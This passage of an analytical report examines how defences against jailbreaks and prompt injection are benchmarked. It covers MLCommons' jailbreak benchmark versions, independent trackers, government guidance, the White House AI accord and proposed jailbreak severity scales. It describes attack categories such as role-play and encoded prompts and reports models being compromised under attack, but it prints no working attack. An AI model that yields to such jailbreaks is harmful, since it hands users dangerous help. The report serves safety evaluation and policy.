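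*Fortress* also has a more useful answer, which is to give each harmful prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, so readers can see which criterion led to a verdict. A shared benchmark could publish its verdicts by question and by type of request. A company that allows its model to help with authorised break-in tests could then drop those requests and recalculate every defence's score. Companies would still have to agree on what each response contained, but not on whether it was acceptable.

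### Who reports the results

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. A developer does not have to falsify anything to benefit from this. Suppose two defences are equally good, and each of five independent benchmarks is equally likely to rank either one first. The chance that at least one benchmark favours a given defence is

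1 − (1/2)^5 ≈ 97%

Both developers can therefore almost certainly find a benchmark on which their own defence wins, and advertise that one.

Independent operators can prevent this by publishing every result, including the embarrassing ones. FAR.AI does so for the four companies on its leaderboard. Gray Swan (2026) funds its own public tests, keeps editorial control, publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and lets anyone reuse the results with attribution. It also sells private evaluations to AI companies and developed 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

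These ties are a reason for caution, but at least one result shows no sign of favouritism. NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection. iAfrica reports that attackers compromised it 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Funding from a source that no tested company controls, such as a government grant or a fee that every company pays regardless of its results, would be a stronger safeguard.

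### What MLCommons has built

MLCommons has come closest to setting an industry standard. Contributors to its jailbreak work include people from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, universities and Singapore's media regulator. This breadth makes wide adoption more plausible, although several contributors work for companies that sell the models under test.

Version 0.5, from October 2025, introduced the resilience gap, the drop in a system's safety score under attack. MLCommons tested 39 text models, and all scored lower under attack. A smaller part of the benchmark covers models that read images as well as text.

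MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Under attack, 29 systems fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their grade. The grades are broad, so a system can keep its grade even when its score gets worse. "Good" covers 7.7% to 23.1% unsafe responses, so a system could go from 8% to 23% and still be Good, while another could drop a grade by going from 23% to 24%. The underlying percentages are much more useful than the grades for comparing defences.

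Some of the resilience gap may come from the judge. MLCommons tuned the judge for its ordinary safety benchmark to avoid passing unsafe responses, which tends to produce false alarms, and the jailbreak benchmark uses an improved subset of that judge. If the false alarms are equally common with and without an attack, they make the measured gap smaller than the true one. They can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose 10% of a system's responses are truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge catches 90% of them. If its false-alarm rate rises from 5% without an attack to 10% under attack, because disguised requests draw strange responses, then

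reported rate without an attack = 0.90 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5%

reported rate under attack = 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 18%

The system would show a gap of 4.5 percentage points even though the attacks achieved nothing. Judge errors are unlikely to explain the drop in all 39 systems, but they could explain some of the smaller drops.

MLCommons removed the systems' names from the results. Goel and colleagues explain that a version 0.5 release is meant to show whether the method gives a useful signal, and that MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks is to test only open-weight models and not name them. This is fair to companies while the measure may still be faulty, but customers cannot use the results to choose a model, and developers with poor scores face no public pressure to improve.

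Version 0.7, from February 2026, describes a method but reports no new scores, and MLCommons says it is not a benchmark release. Its main addition is a classification of single-message attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and assigns each prompt to exactly one category.

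An invented set of 100 prompts shows why this rule matters. Sixty use only role-play, and six of them succeed. Thirty use only encoded text, and six of those succeed. The other ten use both, and all ten succeed.

| Where the tester counts the ten mixed prompts | Success rate for role-play | Success rate for encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Under role-play | 16 of 70, or 23% | 6 of 30, or 20% |
| Under encoding | 6 of 60, or 10% | 16 of 40, or 40% |

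One tester would tell the developer that the two weaknesses are about equally serious, and the other would say that encoding is four times as serious. A fixed rule would give both testers the same answer, but it cannot show whether role-play or encoding is responsible for the results on mixed prompts, and attackers often combine methods. Maple and colleagues have a category for composite prompts and plan further work on newer compound attacks.

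Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for early 2026, and MLCommons has since released it. Three of the eight systems tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one, whereas none of the 39 in version 0.5 did. The attacks and the systems changed between the two versions, so this difference is not evidence that defences improved.

All three versions leave most of a model's lifecycle untested. Maple and colleagues exclude attacks made during training, conversations over several turns, and instructions hidden in web pages or emails. These exclusions make the tests easier to repeat, because every attack is a single message with no earlier conversation. MLCommons lists attacks beyond a single message as future work. Tests of tampering would require a different kind of benchmark that uses training runs instead of prompts.

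### What governments and standards bodies ask for

An official rule can require a company to test its defences without specifying the attacks, the attack budget or the pass mark. Most of what governments and standards bodies have produced so far is of this kind.

In the United States, CAISI, part of the national standards agency NIST, is the government's main point of contact with industry for testing frontier models. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI's draft advice on benchmark tests is to give margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what a test covered. This would improve many published results. If two of 100 attacks succeed, for example, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide to separate most good defences. But two companies could follow the advice and still use different attacks.

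NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists a draft that recommends good practices to developers for managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse a model. NIST is also writing sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), NIST planned to publish a draft for agents by early autumn 2026 and to finish the guidance by 2027. A company can use a list of controls to decide which protections to consider, but not to compare how well two of them work.

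The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' safeguards directly. Davies reports how long its testers took to find universal jailbreaks, and these times are among the most informative public figures on strong defences. But they are research findings, and no developer has to meet a minimum time before releasing a model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. METR (2025), an AI evaluation group, has written an example of a safety framework that a company might adopt. The example is based mainly on the code, though METR cautions that it may not follow the code in full. It has headings for the effectiveness of mitigations, rigorous evaluations and outside assessors, which suggests that companies should test whether their defences work and let others check. None of those headings provides a common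 set of attacks or a pass mark.

Companies' own policies often leave the same gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies had expanded their policies as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

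A benchmark can fit into rules such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Goel and colleagues suggest that a company could set the largest resilience gap it will accept for each kind of harm, record which defences it chose and why, and retest after every change. An auditor could check all of this. But one company could set its limit at five percentage points and another at 20, and both could pass the audit. The standard is still useful because it makes a company follow its own rules consistently, but customers would need to see the limit as well as the certificate.

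The White House accord, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the nearest deadlines. It is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings.

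CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced dates for some of these steps. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committees to meet by then to review compliance. The wording suggests that each company will write its own standards. A company could meet the January deadline with a careful set of adaptive attacks or with a list of old prompts, and the announcement gives no common score that would let outsiders tell the difference.

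The auditors also vary in skill and independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. It is a good question, although her firm sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out. If each auditor uses a different test, a good report may only mean that the company hired a lenient auditor. A common test would expose this, because a second auditor could repeat it and show that the first result was unusually good.

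### Scales for how bad a jailbreak is

When US officials acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, there was no agreed way to describe its severity. CNAS reports that the severity remained in dispute, with Anthropic describing the flaw as potentially narrow and not universal. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since each proposed a severity scale. Both scales resemble CVSS, which security teams use to score ordinary software flaws, and cover only cyberattacks. The table draws on Anthropic's description of its scale and Tom's Hardware's account of the Forum's.

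| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability beyond existing tools, and the number of different tasks on which the jailbreak works | Capability beyond existing tools, and the range of tasks |
| How quickly it could cause trouble | Effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it | Ease of use, and ease of discovery |
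| Final rating | Five levels, from none to critical | Low to critical |
| If the attacker gains no capability | The rating is zero, whatever the other scores | Gain limits the rating from above and below |
| Status | Early draft | Version 1.0, open for comment until 21 December and not yet meant for use |

The strong similarity between the two is good for agreement, though it may only mean that one influenced the other. Anthropic is a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, which lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies would be grading failures of their own products. They know the systems best, but an outside body should have the final say on disputed ratings.

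A rival scale shows how much depends on what a rating is for. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a security vendor, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.30 × S + 0.30 × F)

In 0DIN's formula, V is the share of companies whose models a jailbreak works on, M the share of models, S the share of harmful subjects, and F the average quality of the responses. A jailbreak that works on every model and subject with perfect quality, but gives attackers only what they could get from free tools, scores 10, the maximum, on this formula and zero on Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak that works on all subjects with perfect quality, but on only one model out of ten, from one company out of five, scores 6.65 on 0DIN's formula. It could still rank as critical on Anthropic's scale if that model is far more capable than the others.

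0DIN's score is useful to someone looking for weaknesses that many companies share. Capability gain matters much more to a government deciding whether to restrict a model, and Anthropic and the Forum are right to put it first.

Ratings based on capability gain also change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been rated severe, if no other tool could find it. The same response would be rated zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A benchmark that used these ratings would have to keep the responses and date each rating. Otherwise, a defence could appear better only because attackers' other tools had improved.

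Both scales rate one jailbreak at a time, so neither is a benchmark for defences, but they could make the attack success rate more informative. That rate counts every success equally, so a defence that lets through ten jailbreaks that give attackers nothing new scores worse than one that lets through a single jailbreak that speeds up expert hackers, even though the single jailbreak is more serious. A benchmark could report the number of successes at each severity level. Someone would first have to write a similar scale for biology and chemistry, where testing how much an attacker gains is slower and more dangerous than in software.

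### Who could set a standard

No existing body has everything needed to set a standard. MLCommons has broad membership and a documented method, but it moves slowly and covers only single prompts. Gray Swan and FAR.AI can test new models quickly and publish named results, but each is a single organisation that chooses its own attacks. Government institutes can handle classified material and could negotiate access to closed models. But they have mostly advised on how to test, and a government that is also a large customer of AI companies has its own interests.

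The most workable arrangement is to divide the work among several organisations. A consortium such as MLCommons could maintain the public method and the shared starting models. Independent operators could keep the attacks secret and run them, with government institutes handling the tests that involve weapons. Regulators could then require companies to publish the results without having to design the tests themselves. Someone also needs to test attacks on weights, and the TamperBench team is the obvious candidate to run a fine-tuning test because its software already exists.

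The accord gives the six companies an early opportunity to start, since they have already agreed to meet about standards and the auditors they hire this month will need tests to run. If the companies had every auditor run the same attacks with the same budget and judge, the results would be comparable from the first round, even if each auditor added other tests. The companies have little commercial reason to do this, because at least one of them would come last. Large customers could change that by asking for the common result before they buy.
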